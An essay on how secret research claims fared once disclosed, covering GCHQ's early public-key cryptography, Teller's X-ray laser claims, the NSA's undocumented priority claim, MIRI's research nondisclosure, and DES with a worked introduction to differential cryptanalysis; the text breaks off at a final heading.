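# How Secret Research Claims Held Up Once They Were Revealed

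## Kinds of secret research claim and how they come to be tested

Secret research is scientific or technical work that the people doing it keep from outsiders. Governments do it to gain or protect a military advantage, companies to stay ahead of competitors, and a few private institutes because they think their findings could cause harm if others had them. Some of this work eventually becomes public, and outsiders can then check whether the results were what the people who kept them secret believed or said they were.

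*The history of Non-Secret Encryption* describes how James Ellis, working for the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in 1970 that two people could exchange a secure message without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973. Researchers at American universities published the general idea in 1976 and essentially the same method in 1977, and modern communications rely on it for their security. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* confirms that GCHQ did not make its staff's earlier work public until 1997.

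In the other case, from the United States, the physicist Edward Teller of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory wrote to the chief US arms negotiator in December 1984 about an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. He said that a single module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a review by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, examined this letter and others. In February 1986 Livermore's director told a House committee that there were no data to support such a use, and the weapon was never built.

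Ellis and Cocks had real results and did not ask outsiders to believe in them, whereas Teller asked senior officials to believe a claim that his own laboratory could not support with data. How often do secret results turn out to be real, and how much should that count when a group today says it has results it cannot show?

### Silent, announced and attributed

The encryption work was a *silent result*, meaning that its holders did not tell outsiders it existed until they revealed it. Silent results that prove real are good evidence that a closed group can be ahead of open science, sometimes by years. They are much weaker evidence that outsiders should trust such a group's claims, because the group made none before revealing the result. Silent results are also subject to a selection effect, because some kinds of secret are more likely to come out than others. A laboratory that ran twenty hidden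 projects and later revealed only the three that worked would look to outsiders as if it had never been wrong.

An *announced but withheld result* is one whose holders tell others that it exists, or what it achieves, without showing the evidence. The audience can be tiny, as with Teller's letter, which was secret from the public. The negotiator who received it still counts as an outsider, because he was given a description of a design that Livermore had not yet put through a nuclear test. Only claims of this kind let us test whether secretive groups deserve belief, because we can compare each statement with what people found later and count how often the statements were right.

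A closed group that announces a breakthrough deserves some credit because of the silent successes, such as GCHQ's invention of public-key encryption, which make it more plausible that such a group could have what it describes. But those successes don't show that people seeking money, recruits or influence describe their work accurately, and an outsider has only the description to go on.

An *attributed programme* is secret work that outsiders, such as a rival's intelligence service, say a group is doing. Hecht reports in *The History of the X-ray Laser* that rumours of X-ray laser breakthroughs behind the Iron Curtain occasionally circulated in the 1970s, but no conclusive evidence of them ever surfaced. In the 1980s, American defence officials suggested that a Soviet laser site in Kazakhstan housed a prototype anti-satellite weapon. When such an attribution turns out to be wrong, the error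 belongs to the outsiders who made it, as the Soviet physicists had claimed nothing themselves. A tally of attributed programmes therefore measures how well outsiders guess, but has little bearing on whether to trust a laboratory's claims about its own work.

The same project can produce more than one kind of claim, so the label applies to a particular claim made to a particular audience, not to the whole project. Livermore's first successful test of a bomb-driven X-ray laser, in November 1980, was secret from the public, but Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were soon promoting the idea to officials in the new Reagan administration. In February 1981 the magazine *Aviation Week* printed a leaked account of the test.

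### Classification, clearance and compartments

Most government secrets of this kind are *classified*, meaning that the law restricts them to people with official clearance and a need to know. In the United States the rules come almost entirely from presidential orders, the main exception being nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify information only if it falls into one of several categories, including weapons, cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security, and only if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. The label "Confidential" means that disclosure would cause damage, "Secret" serious damage and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage. Officials may not classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security, or classify anything to hide mistakes or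 prevent embarrassment.

Lauren Harper calls overclassification rampant and the decisions behind it mostly subjective in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 decisions to make something secret for the first time and 49 million decisions to carry existing secrets over into new documents.

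A *clearance* is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified material. To see any of it, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that a specific government task requires the information. For especially sensitive work, an agency can create a *compartment*, which the American rules call a special access program, with its own stricter list of readers. The agency must keep that list reasonably short. In extreme cases, it can limit access within the office that oversees government secrecy to that office's director.

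These rules exist to stop leaks, but they also reduce the number of people who can criticize the research. A physicist with the highest clearance can work down the corridor from a doubtful experiment and still have no right to see the readings.

### How secrets come out

*Declassification* is the official release of material that had been classified. American records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, unless an agency obtains an exemption. The permitted grounds include information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, impair American code systems or weaken an up-to-date weapon. Records about codes and weapons of mass destruction are therefore among the least likely to be released at 25 years. Most exempted records must be released by 50 years, though key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction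 can stay secret longer. Automatic release began under an earlier order, which President Clinton signed in 1995. In *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, David (2007) found that this order opened a fairly large share of the records that agencies reviewed, but that many high-level documents stayed exempt. Because of such exemptions, the records available to historians aren't a random sample.

The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes other official routes. A citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation can ask an agency to review a particular document, and can appeal a refusal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Freedom of information requests help less, because the law exempts properly classified material. The intelligence committees of Congress can vote to begin a release, and the president can order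 one. Anyone making a request must describe the document well enough for the agency to find it. Nobody can do that for a discovery they have never heard of, so discoveries whose existence is secret mostly stay hidden until their holders choose to reveal them.

Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only when further secrecy can bring no benefit, and then for the sake of historical accuracy. GCHQ held back his history for some 11 years after he wrote it, and he died before it came out. *UK spooks invent RSA* (Gutmann, 1997) passed on to a mailing list a note in which the agency explained that there had been no urgency. Cocks, one of the main contributors to the early work, had since solved an important problem highlighted at a recent cryptography conference and was due to present his solution at another. The agency thought this was the right moment to tell the story.

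Leaks are quicker but harder to confirm. Under American rules, leaked information stays classified, so officials who know the truth still cannot discuss it. *Aviation Week* reported that the X-ray laser had reached a peak power of several hundred terawatts, but Hecht notes that nobody has ever officially confirmed the figure.

Obtaining a secret document also doesn't test the claims in it. If the document contains an encryption method, any competent mathematician can check whether it works. But someone reading a report on a weapons test learns only what the physicists thought they had measured. According to GAO, Lowell Wood briefed the director of the CIA on the X-ray laser in April 1985 using nuclear test results that Livermore later found to be incorrect. A historian who found only that briefing would have an authentic document with incorrect results in it.

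In open science, other researchers usually test a claim by repeating the experiment. In 1972 John Kepros and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that they had made an X-ray laser by firing an ordinary laser at copper sulphate dissolved in Knox gelatin. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and interest faded quickly. But repeating Livermore's X-ray laser experiment required a nuclear bomb.

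When secret research cannot be repeated directly, people have compared dated internal papers with later open discoveries, sent in reviewers with access to the secret data, or inspected the site. Sometimes the only account is the one the group that held the secret gives afterwards. This is probably the weakest check when the group reports a success, but it is fairly strong when the group reports a failure, because it has little reason to invent one.

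### What counts as holding up

A claim is *confirmed* if checking finds the result real as described, *overstated* if the result was real but smaller than described, and *refuted* if the result was not real. It is *unresolved*, not refuted, if outsiders still have no way to check it. Some true claims will stay unresolved for decades because the evidence involves weapons design. When many claims are unresolved, the true success rate could be higher or lower than any estimate.

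A single verdict can still mislead, because it combines three questions: whether the result was real, whether it was as large as its holders said, and whether it was first. The answers differ for the X-ray laser. Hecht thinks the nuclear programme can reasonably claim the first X-ray laser of any kind. But a test in December 1985 showed that the beam was dimmer than the physicists had believed, and their efforts to focus it, which missile defence would have required, failed. Livermore's claim would probably be marked as confirmed if the question were only whether it had an X-ray laser, but not if the question were about the weapon. For people deciding what to fund, the size of a result usually matters more than whether it exists, since a missile shield, for example, needs a beam that is bright enough at a certain distance.

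Priority matters specifically for judging whether closed groups get ahead of open research. A real result that came second doesn't count as getting ahead, and only dated evidence can settle the order. Whether a result was as large as claimed hardly applies to silent results, since there was no public claim to compare them with.

Forecasts also need to be judged separately from reports of what a group had already done. Teller's letters mixed reports of Livermore's work with predictions of what it might soon do, and he hedged the predictions with words like "potentially" and "in principle". A hedged prediction that fails is not a false report, though it can do just as much harm to someone who relied on it.

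### Why some AI safety researchers withhold their work

AI safety research looks for ways to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. One branch, alignment, tries to get these systems to pursue the goals people intend. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in this field, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

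Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI at the time, explained the worry by comparing two kinds of insight. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that the error never exceeds what the user assumed. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so an alignment insight like it would be harmless to share. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. An alignment insight like that might help other people build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight an idea would turn out to be, and concluded that MIRI should be slow to release anything.

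Soares also had more everyday reasons for secrecy. Researchers who expected to publish were shying away from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he doubted that half-formed ideas would help them much.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty in attracting and assessing new researchers and less scientific feedback from people elsewhere. Prospective donors would also find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. Yet the same post invited engineers to apply for jobs, and described the hidden research as exciting and possibly a way into the whole list of basic alignment problems. Soares also announced, in modest terms, a result that he was withholding. He said he had solved the original version of a problem from MIRI's published agenda,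 with a paper to follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

The danger argument may well be sincere, and it gives a reason for silence other than having nothing to show. But a group that believed it would stay silent whether its research was going well or badly, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the silence itself. A donor reading the post in 2018 could look at what MIRI had published before the policy changed and ask how often similar claims by other groups had turned out to be right.

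## British documents on public-key encryption, and the NSA's undocumented claim to it

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret. This was usually a *key*, a string of digits that set up the cipher machine at both ends. Anyone who obtained the key could read every message, so someone had to deliver it safely to both ends before the first message was sent. Cryptographers call this the key distribution problem, and for armies it was largely a matter of cost. In G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), Clifford Cocks recalls that military communications were reaching lower and lower levels, and that staff still had to deliver the keys for every device by hand, store them carefully and then destroy them. Singh (1999), in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography*, writes that the British military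 asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look into the problem in early 1969.

### Ellis's three tables

Ellis, like everyone else, assumed that the sender and the recipient must share something that an eavesdropper lacks. He changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from October 1944 about private conversations over a short wire. In the scheme it described, the recipient adds noise to the line while the sender talks. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows what noise he added and can subtract it. The scheme works without any prior agreement between the two because the recipient takes part in the encryption.

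In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis (1970) set out to show that a digital system could have the same property. He treated a cipher machine as a look-up table, since a large enough table can reproduce whatever a machine does. He used three tables and assumed the eavesdropper had copies of all of them.

The first table, M1, is a list of numbers in random order. The recipient picks a secret number k, looks up the entry at position k, and sends that entry, x, to the sender. M2 is a grid in which every column holds the same numbers in a different random order. To send the message, a number p, the sender looks up position p in column x and sends back the entry there, z. M3 is a grid whose column k reverses column x of M2, so the recipient looks up position z in column k and finds p.

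Suppose the recipient picks 2 and the second entry in M1 is 5, so he sends 5. The sender's message is 3. He looks up position 3 in column 5 of M2, finds 8, and sends that back. Column 2 of M3 reverses column 5 of M2, so the recipient looks up position 8 in column 2 of M3 and finds the message, 3.

The eavesdropper has seen the 5 and the 8. He can search column 5 of M2 for an 8, or search M1 for a 5, and either search will eventually succeed. But if the message is 100 bits long, about 20 letters, the column has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros. With a key of similar length, M1 is just as long, and he has no shortcut because the entries are in random order.

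Ellis pointed out that nobody could build tables of that size for the legitimate users either. His existence proof meant that no theorem could rule such a system out and that it made sense to look for a practical version. His own attempts had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times", but he warned that the gap between showing that something is possible and doing it can be immense.

Ellis's colleague Richard Walton told Singh that GCHQ's experts agreed with the argument but couldn't see how to use it. Walton was paraphrasing internal memos, and he held up the lid of his briefcase so that Singh couldn't read them. GCHQ searched for three years without finding a way to use the idea.

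### Cocks's prime numbers

Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973, having specialised in number theory at Cambridge. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, told him about Ellis's idea as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that he solved the problem in no more than half an hour. He did not know how long other people had been stuck on it, which may have helped.

Cocks set out the method in a few short paragraphs in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November 1973. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out their product, N. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from N takes far more work. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides the result by N and sends only the remainder. Mathematicians write "mod N" for the remainder after division by N.

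If P = 7 and Q = 11, then N = 77. If the message is 2, the ciphertext (the scrambled message sent over the line) is 2⁷⁷ mod 77 = 18.

To read it, the recipient works out two numbers, which requires knowing 7 and 11 separately. For the first, P′, the product P × P′ must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1. Here P′ is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which is one more than a multiple of 10. The second, Q′, follows the same rule with the primes swapped. It is 5, because 11 × 5 = 55, one more than a multiple of 6. He then calculates 18³ mod 11 and 18⁵ mod 7. Both equal 2, and 2 is the only number below 77 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by both 11 and 7, so the message is 2.

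This works because, by a theorem of Fermat's, raising a number to the power 11 doesn't change its remainder mod 11. Raising the message to the power 77 is the same as raising it to the power 11 and then to the power 7, so mod 11 it has the same effect as raising it to the power 7. Raising the result to the power 3 undoes this, because 7 × 3 is one more than a multiple of 10, and by the same theorem, raising a number to such a power doesn't change its remainder mod 11. The calculation mod 7 works in the same way.

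RSA, the method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published at MIT in April 1977, is slightly more general than Cocks's. The recipient announces N and a second number, e. The sender raises the message to the power e, and the recipient raises the result to a secret power d, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (P − 1)(Q − 1). When e equals N, the sender's step is the same as in Cocks's note. In the example, (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 60 and d is 53, because 77 × 53 = 4,081, which is one more than a multiple of 60. The recipient computes 18⁵³ mod 77 and gets 2 again.

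Cocks also required that neither prime divide the other minus one, which is exactly the condition for a suitable d to exist when e = N. His recipient decrypted with two small exponents instead of the single large one in the standard description of RSA. This is quicker, and people now use the same shortcut with RSA. RSA adds a free choice of e, so the sender's calculation can be very simple. In his 1987 history, Ellis called the differences superficial, and for encryption that seems right.

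### Williamson's exponents, and how far ahead GCHQ was

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, didn't believe the result when Cocks explained it. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a flaw. He didn't find one, but came up with another method.

*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes a scheme that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it. The recipient adds a second padlock and posts it back, the sender removes his own padlock and returns the box, and the recipient removes the last one. Mathematically, each padlock is a secret power. The sender raises the message to one power and the recipient raises the result to another, and because the order of the powers makes no difference, each can later undo his own. The scheme needs three transmissions,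 so the two sides send three bits for every bit of message.

A second paper, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 10 August 1976), describes a method in which each side sends only one number. Both sides, and any eavesdropper, know a base and a modulus, say 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ mod 11, which is 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11, which is 5. The first raises 5 to the power 3, the second raises 8 to the power 4, and mod 11 both get 4. They can use this shared number as an ordinary key, though neither has sent it. To find it, an eavesdropper would have to work out a secret power from 8 or 5, which is easy here but very hard with large numbers. Cryptographers know this method as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford.

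| Idea | Date of GCHQ paper | Date of open paper |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 |
| Method based on multiplying two primes (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | None released | November 1976 |
| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | None | October 1977 |

GCHQ was more than six years ahead on the idea and more than three years ahead on the prime-number method. On key exchange, the papers show a lead of only three months, although popular accounts usually date Williamson's discovery to 1974. Ellis did write that Williamson thought of the simpler scheme much earlier than he wrote it up, and the January 1974 paper relies on a closely related hard problem. But the claim of a longer lead on the exact method that Diffie and Hellman published depends on Ellis's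 memory.

The academics had no help from the secret work, and Singh describes their discovery as wholly independent. They also had little encouragement. Hellman recalled in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that most of his colleagues thought it crazy to enter a field where the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had spent heavily for decades, and doubted he could find anything new. For the idea of public-key encryption and for RSA, his colleagues were right that a government had made the discovery first, but it was the British government.

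### Are the released papers genuine?

GCHQ posted Ellis's history on the web in December 1997 and later added the papers from the 1970s. Anyone can confirm that the methods work by doing the calculations above. But the dates need checking, because after 1977 anybody could have copied RSA from the open literature.

GCHQ also stood to gain from publishing the story. Walton told Singh that by the mid-1980s the agency wanted to win the confidence of customers outside the military and the diplomatic service, and that it considered publishing in 1984. It dropped the plan after Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*.

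The documents GCHQ put online in the 1990s were retyped copies. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, reported that CESG, the branch of GCHQ where all three men had worked, was unwilling to supply the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". The computer security researcher Ross Anderson also questioned the claim. He suggested that officials might have altered the papers while declassifying them, crediting CESG to avoid naming GCHQ. Such a change would not affect the mathematics or the dates, but it would raise doubts about what else had been changed.

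American files provide a check that doesn't depend on GCHQ's website. In response to a freedom of information request, the NSA released *The Authentication Problem*, a paper Ellis wrote in December 1977, with its references blacked out. Ellis wrote that people were now considering possible applications of non-secret encryption, and that many of them worried about impostors. This is consistent with a programme that had been running for years, but RSA had been public for eight months by then, so the paper can't show who was first.

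An NSA memo from the previous year is better evidence. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's history centre, Bomgardner describes a memo that Andrew Arenth of the agency wrote on 15 October 1976, almost six months before RSA appeared. Arenth credited a top secret 1974 paper by Williamson with a method based on the difficulty of computing logarithms over a finite field, that is, of working back from a result to the power that produced it. Williamson's paper of January 1974, as released, cites Cocks's note of November 1973 and compares the two methods. So unless someone later rewrote Williamson's references, Cocks had his method on paper well before the MIT group had theirs.

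David Boak's lectures on the NSA's efforts to protect American communications were collected in *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973). A second volume, from July 1981, has a short chapter on public-key cryptography. In one copy that the NSA released, a censor had blacked out a paragraph of this chapter. A fuller text from NSA files, released through an appeals panel in October 2015, includes the missing paragraph, according to which a British colleague had put forward the "identical idea" five years before the academics, and both agencies had been studying it ever since. The NSA is GCHQ's closest ally, so it is not a neutral source. But the chapter was secret, intended for readers inside the agency, and dates from 16 years before GCHQ said anything in public, so it seems unlikely that it was meant to deceive anyone.

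GCHQ eventually answered Field's complaint about originals, at least in part. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency's director, Robert Hannigan, published two of Ellis's 1970 papers in March 2016 to accompany a speech at MIT. The scan of Ellis's typescript, marked SECRET, matches the retyped version apart from small errors.

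The copying seems to have been careless in places. In the released text of his 1976 paper, Williamson estimates that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to generate 1,600 bits of key, at 25 milliseconds per basic step. At that speed it would take about 90 hours. He must have meant microseconds, and the typist presumably turned a Greek μ into an m. Someone doctoring the papers to impress cryptographers would probably have fixed that error and cut the opening, where Williamson admits that he has "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption".

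Williamson's 1974 remark that Cocks's method requires transmitting two bits for every bit of message is more puzzling. Nothing in Cocks's note suggests this, because one N can serve for many messages. Williamson may have been thinking of a single message, for which the recipient first has to send an N of about the same length, or he may have had a fuller version of Cocks's work than we have.

Diffie accepted the British claim, although he had the most credit to lose. He had heard a rumour of it by September 1982, when he drove to Cheltenham to meet Ellis. According to Diffie, Ellis admitted that the academics had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. But in a classified memo that month, Ellis wrote that he had denied even being a cryptographer, and that when Diffie asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, he replied, "that is what you did. Who said I did?" Ellis had a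 reason not to report an indiscretion to his employers, so Diffie's version may well be right. In either case, the story was circulating 15 years before GCHQ published it on its website.

The British result is therefore confirmed. It was real, and for the basic idea and the prime-number method it was also first.

### What GCHQ missed, and what it didn't use

Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ did not anticipate the *knapsack* schemes that Ralph Merkle and Hellman published. These schemes hide a message in a sum. The eavesdropper has a long list of numbers and a total, and must work out which numbers on the list add up to that total. Ellis added that the security of such schemes is weak, so missing them was not much of a loss.

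Digital signatures were a bigger one. A signature lets anybody check who sent a message, and RSA provides it with almost no extra work, because the public and secret powers undo each other in either order. In the earlier example, the owner of the primes can sign the message 2 by raising it to his secret power, 53, which gives 74. Anyone can then raise 74 to the public power, 77, and get back 2. Only someone who could work out the secret power would know to send 74. Cocks's own numbers could therefore have produced signatures, but none of the papers from 1970 to 1976 that GCHQ has released mentions this.

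In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never understood its significance. He writes that soldiers trust the chain of command and rarely need to deal securely with strangers, so the problems that digital signatures solve didn't occur to military cryptographers. He also thinks GCHQ failed to see the method as a way of distributing keys, but GCHQ's own papers prove him wrong. Ellis named "remote key setting" as a very worthwhile use in 1970, and Williamson's 1976 scheme was designed to produce keys.

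The 1981 NSA chapter does, however, support Schneier on signatures. It lists impersonation among the drawbacks of public-key encryption, because anybody can send you a message in your public key, and you must either accept it or find a way to authenticate it. Diffie and Hellman had described digital signatures five years earlier, and the title of the RSA paper began with "A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures".

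GCHQ didn't use its discovery either, at least not early on. This was partly because computers were slow, as Williamson's five minutes for 1,600 bits suggests, and partly because of doubts about security. Williamson had no proof that the method was secure, and he wrote that he needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell takes this as a sign of the harm done by isolation, since an academic could have asked anyone in the world. That is a little unfair to GCHQ, which employed Cocks, who knew number theory. But Williamson also admitted that he couldn't follow the new open research on how hard a calculation has to be, and outside colleagues would surely have helped with that.

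The NSA's doubts lasted longer. The 1981 chapter mentions keys of around 1,000 bits and the risk that one transmission error would make a whole message unreadable. Nobody had proved that factoring large numbers was hard, and the author wasn't ready to accept public-key encryption as "a wave of the future". By 1986, according to Campbell, American engineers had put RSA in monitoring equipment around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

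The secret researchers also misjudged how close their rivals were. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in another classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to turn their concept into a working method. Bomgardner notes that the two had a working method a month later.

GCHQ was years ahead of public research, but its staff seem to have undervalued their discovery. Teller made the opposite error when he overstated the X-ray laser results in his letters. People who never have to convince others that a result matters have less reason to exaggerate it, and perhaps also less reason to find out how important it is.

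### The NSA's claim to have been first

Admiral Bobby Inman, while director of the NSA, reportedly claimed that the agency had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman. The account comes from a lecture by Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, which Peterson (2013) describes in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. Inman offered no method, paper or other evidence, so the claim is a clear example of an announced but withheld result.

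Campbell's account of the same claim dates the NSA's discovery to the early 1970s. The date matters because a mid-1960s discovery would have preceded Ellis's, whereas by the early 1970s the NSA could have got the idea from GCHQ, which is almost exactly what the 1981 chapter describes.

The evidence for the earlier date comes mostly from a 1993 conference, where Jim Frazer, who had recently retired from a senior post at the NSA, gave a talk on the early control of nuclear weapons. He discussed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160), which President Kennedy signed in June 1962. It concerned permissive action links, the locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. Bellovin later reported that Frazer called the memorandum the basis for the NSA's invention of public-key cryptography, and that Gustavus Simmons, who had worked on these locks at Sandia National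 Laboratories, nodded vigorously.

Bellovin's earlier account was a little more cautious. In a January 1994 message, which May (1994) passed on to a mailing list in *Did NSA know about Public Key before Diffie and Hellman did?*, he recalled both men agreeing that the memorandum was at least the "forerunner" of public-key systems. That could mean the memorandum only raised a question that somebody later answered.

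Matt Blaze, a colleague of Bellovin's, asked the Kennedy Library for the memorandum and got it declassified, except for parts of an attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Bellovin found nothing in the released text that showed the NSA had public-key encryption, and the lock didn't require it. He sketched a device that would have met the requirements with the hardware of the time: a memory holding the correct code and a circuit to compare it with the operator's entry, all encased in epoxy. Reading that kind of memory erased it, so an operator would get only one attempt. Bellovin also doubted that anyone could have built a reliable public-key device with 1963 technology, and reliability was one of the stated goals. The first locks the military fitted were mechanical, with five-digit combinations.

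Simmons's account also casts doubt on the claim. He was one of the main people designing nuclear locks, but if the NSA had invented public-key cryptography for them, it hadn't told him. He said at the same conference that he learned about the technique from Martin Gardner's column in a popular magazine while flying to Australia to give a talk, and that he tore up his slides and wrote a new talk.

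Bellovin nevertheless thinks the claim is plausible. The NSA may have considered the technique too sensitive to share with Simmons, who did not need it to build an adequate lock. The agency also employed many good mathematicians, and researchers working in the open took only about two years to get from the first idea to RSA. Wayner (1997), in *British Document Outlines Early Encryption Discovery*, quotes Bellovin as saying that asking the question is the hard part, and that he thought the memorandum had led the NSA to ask it.

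By the 2013 lecture, Bellovin had a more specific argument. An unredacted sentence in Wiesner's memo says that the equipment would "deter" unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons. Bellovin took the word to suggest a wish to prove afterwards who had given an order, which digital signatures can do.

That is a lot to infer from one word, since an ordinary lock also deters people. If the NSA had looked for signatures in 1962 and found them, it is strange that its own lecturer was still worrying about impostors in 1981. The argument from talent isn't very strong either, since GCHQ's mathematicians had the question from January 1970 and needed almost four years and a new recruit to answer it. If the NSA already had the answer, it would have had to keep quiet about it throughout those years while working very closely with GCHQ.

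Later releases have not supported the American claim. The 1981 chapter credits a British colleague with the idea and mentions no earlier American work. According to Bomgardner, Arenth credited Williamson in the 1976 memo. Bomgardner was writing for the NSA's history centre around the time the agency honoured Diffie in 2020. That would have been a natural time to mention an American predecessor, but he named only the British.

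None of this refutes Inman's claim to a discovery in the 1960s. Boak and Arenth may not have had access to the relevant compartment, and the blacked-out parts of Wiesner's memo could contain supporting evidence. In 1997 the historian David Kahn told Wayner that he had asked the NSA to declassify its side of the story. A staff member had reported speaking to "the guys who did this" and said they didn't want to be interviewed. The claim remains unresolved, though on the present evidence it is probably wrong.

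## The hidden design rules of the Data Encryption Standard

The NSA's part in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) is much easier to judge than its claim to public-key cryptography, for which Inman gave outsiders nothing to test. The US government adopted DES in January 1977 to protect its unclassified data. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, had published the entire method in March 1975. IBM had designed the cipher and the NSA had examined it, and both said it was sound. They withheld only the reasons for the design, so DES was an announced but withheld result, though an unusually large part of it was public.

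The work began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. A thief who tapped the line could record a message authorising a payout and resend it repeatedly. Horst Feistel, a researcher at IBM, already had a cipher called Lucifer, and a team under the engineer Walter Tuchman reworked it to fit on a single chip. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which set technical standards for the government, was also looking for a cipher. IBM offered its cipher to NBS in 1974, and NBS asked the NSA to evaluate it.

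Levy's *Crypto* (2001), a history based largely on interviews, describes the bargain the NSA offered Tuchman that year. IBM would develop the cipher in secret and accept limits on exports, and in return the agency's codebreakers would search it for weaknesses. IBM's staff could present their work at briefings, but the rules barred the NSA's staff from discussing it with them. The agency would then tell IBM if any of the work was too sensitive to reveal.

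Outsiders worried most about the *S-boxes*, eight small tables that do the crucial part of the scrambling. Their entries look arbitrary, and critics feared that whoever chose them had built in a *trap door*, a hidden pattern that would let the NSA read messages without the key. Hellman, Diffie and five colleagues spent a month in 1976 trying to break the cipher. They failed, but reported a "suspicious structure" in the S-boxes that might be deliberate. They also argued that the NSA, whose job was to read other people's messages, wouldn't want a really strong cipher in general use.

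NBS held two workshops to settle the matter, and critics there asked for the design rules. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM replied that the NSA's testing had uncovered sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. This answer was consistent with IBM hiding either a trap door or a defence.

### Following two messages at once

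Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the S-boxes, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had kept secret a method of attack now known as differential cryptanalysis.

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and mixes them over 16 rounds. In each round, it combines one half with part of the key, passes the result through lookup tables called S-boxes, and uses the output to change the other half. It combines bits with an operation called XOR, which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. For each S-box, DES XORs six bits of the message with six bits of the key and looks up the result in the table, which returns four bits.

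A codebreaker who tries to follow one message through all this soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box. In differential cryptanalysis he follows two messages and keeps track only of the difference between them. Suppose the six message bits at the first S-box are 101100 in one message and 011000 in the other. Their difference is 110100. If the key bits are 011100, the table actually receives 110000 and 000100, and these also differ by 110100. Any other key would leave the same difference, because it changes both messages in the same places. In symbols, with ⊕ for XOR:

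(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

So the codebreaker knows the difference between the two inputs to the table without knowing the key. The difference between the outputs does depend on the key, but he can make a good guess. There are 32 pairs of inputs that differ by 110100, and 16 possible output differences. If the table spread the pairs evenly, each output difference would come from two of them. In the first S-box, only eight of the 16 occur, and 0010 comes from eight of the 32 pairs, so a guess of 0010 is right one time in four. It is right in this example, since the table turns 110000 into 1111 and 000100 into 1101.

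The guess for one round supplies the difference that goes into a later one. The codebreaker strings these guesses into a pattern that runs through the whole cipher and predicts how the two encrypted messages should differ. He then has the target machine encrypt an enormous number of message pairs with the right starting difference and looks for a pair that comes out as predicted. When he finds one, his guesses were probably right all the way through, and he can start working out the key. If he knows that a difference of 110100 went into the first S-box and a difference of 0010 came out, only 16 of the 64 possible inputs fit. He also knows the message bits at the last round, because they appear in the encrypted text, so only 16 values remain for the six key bits used at that S-box, and further pairs narrow these down.

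### How the rules blocked the attack

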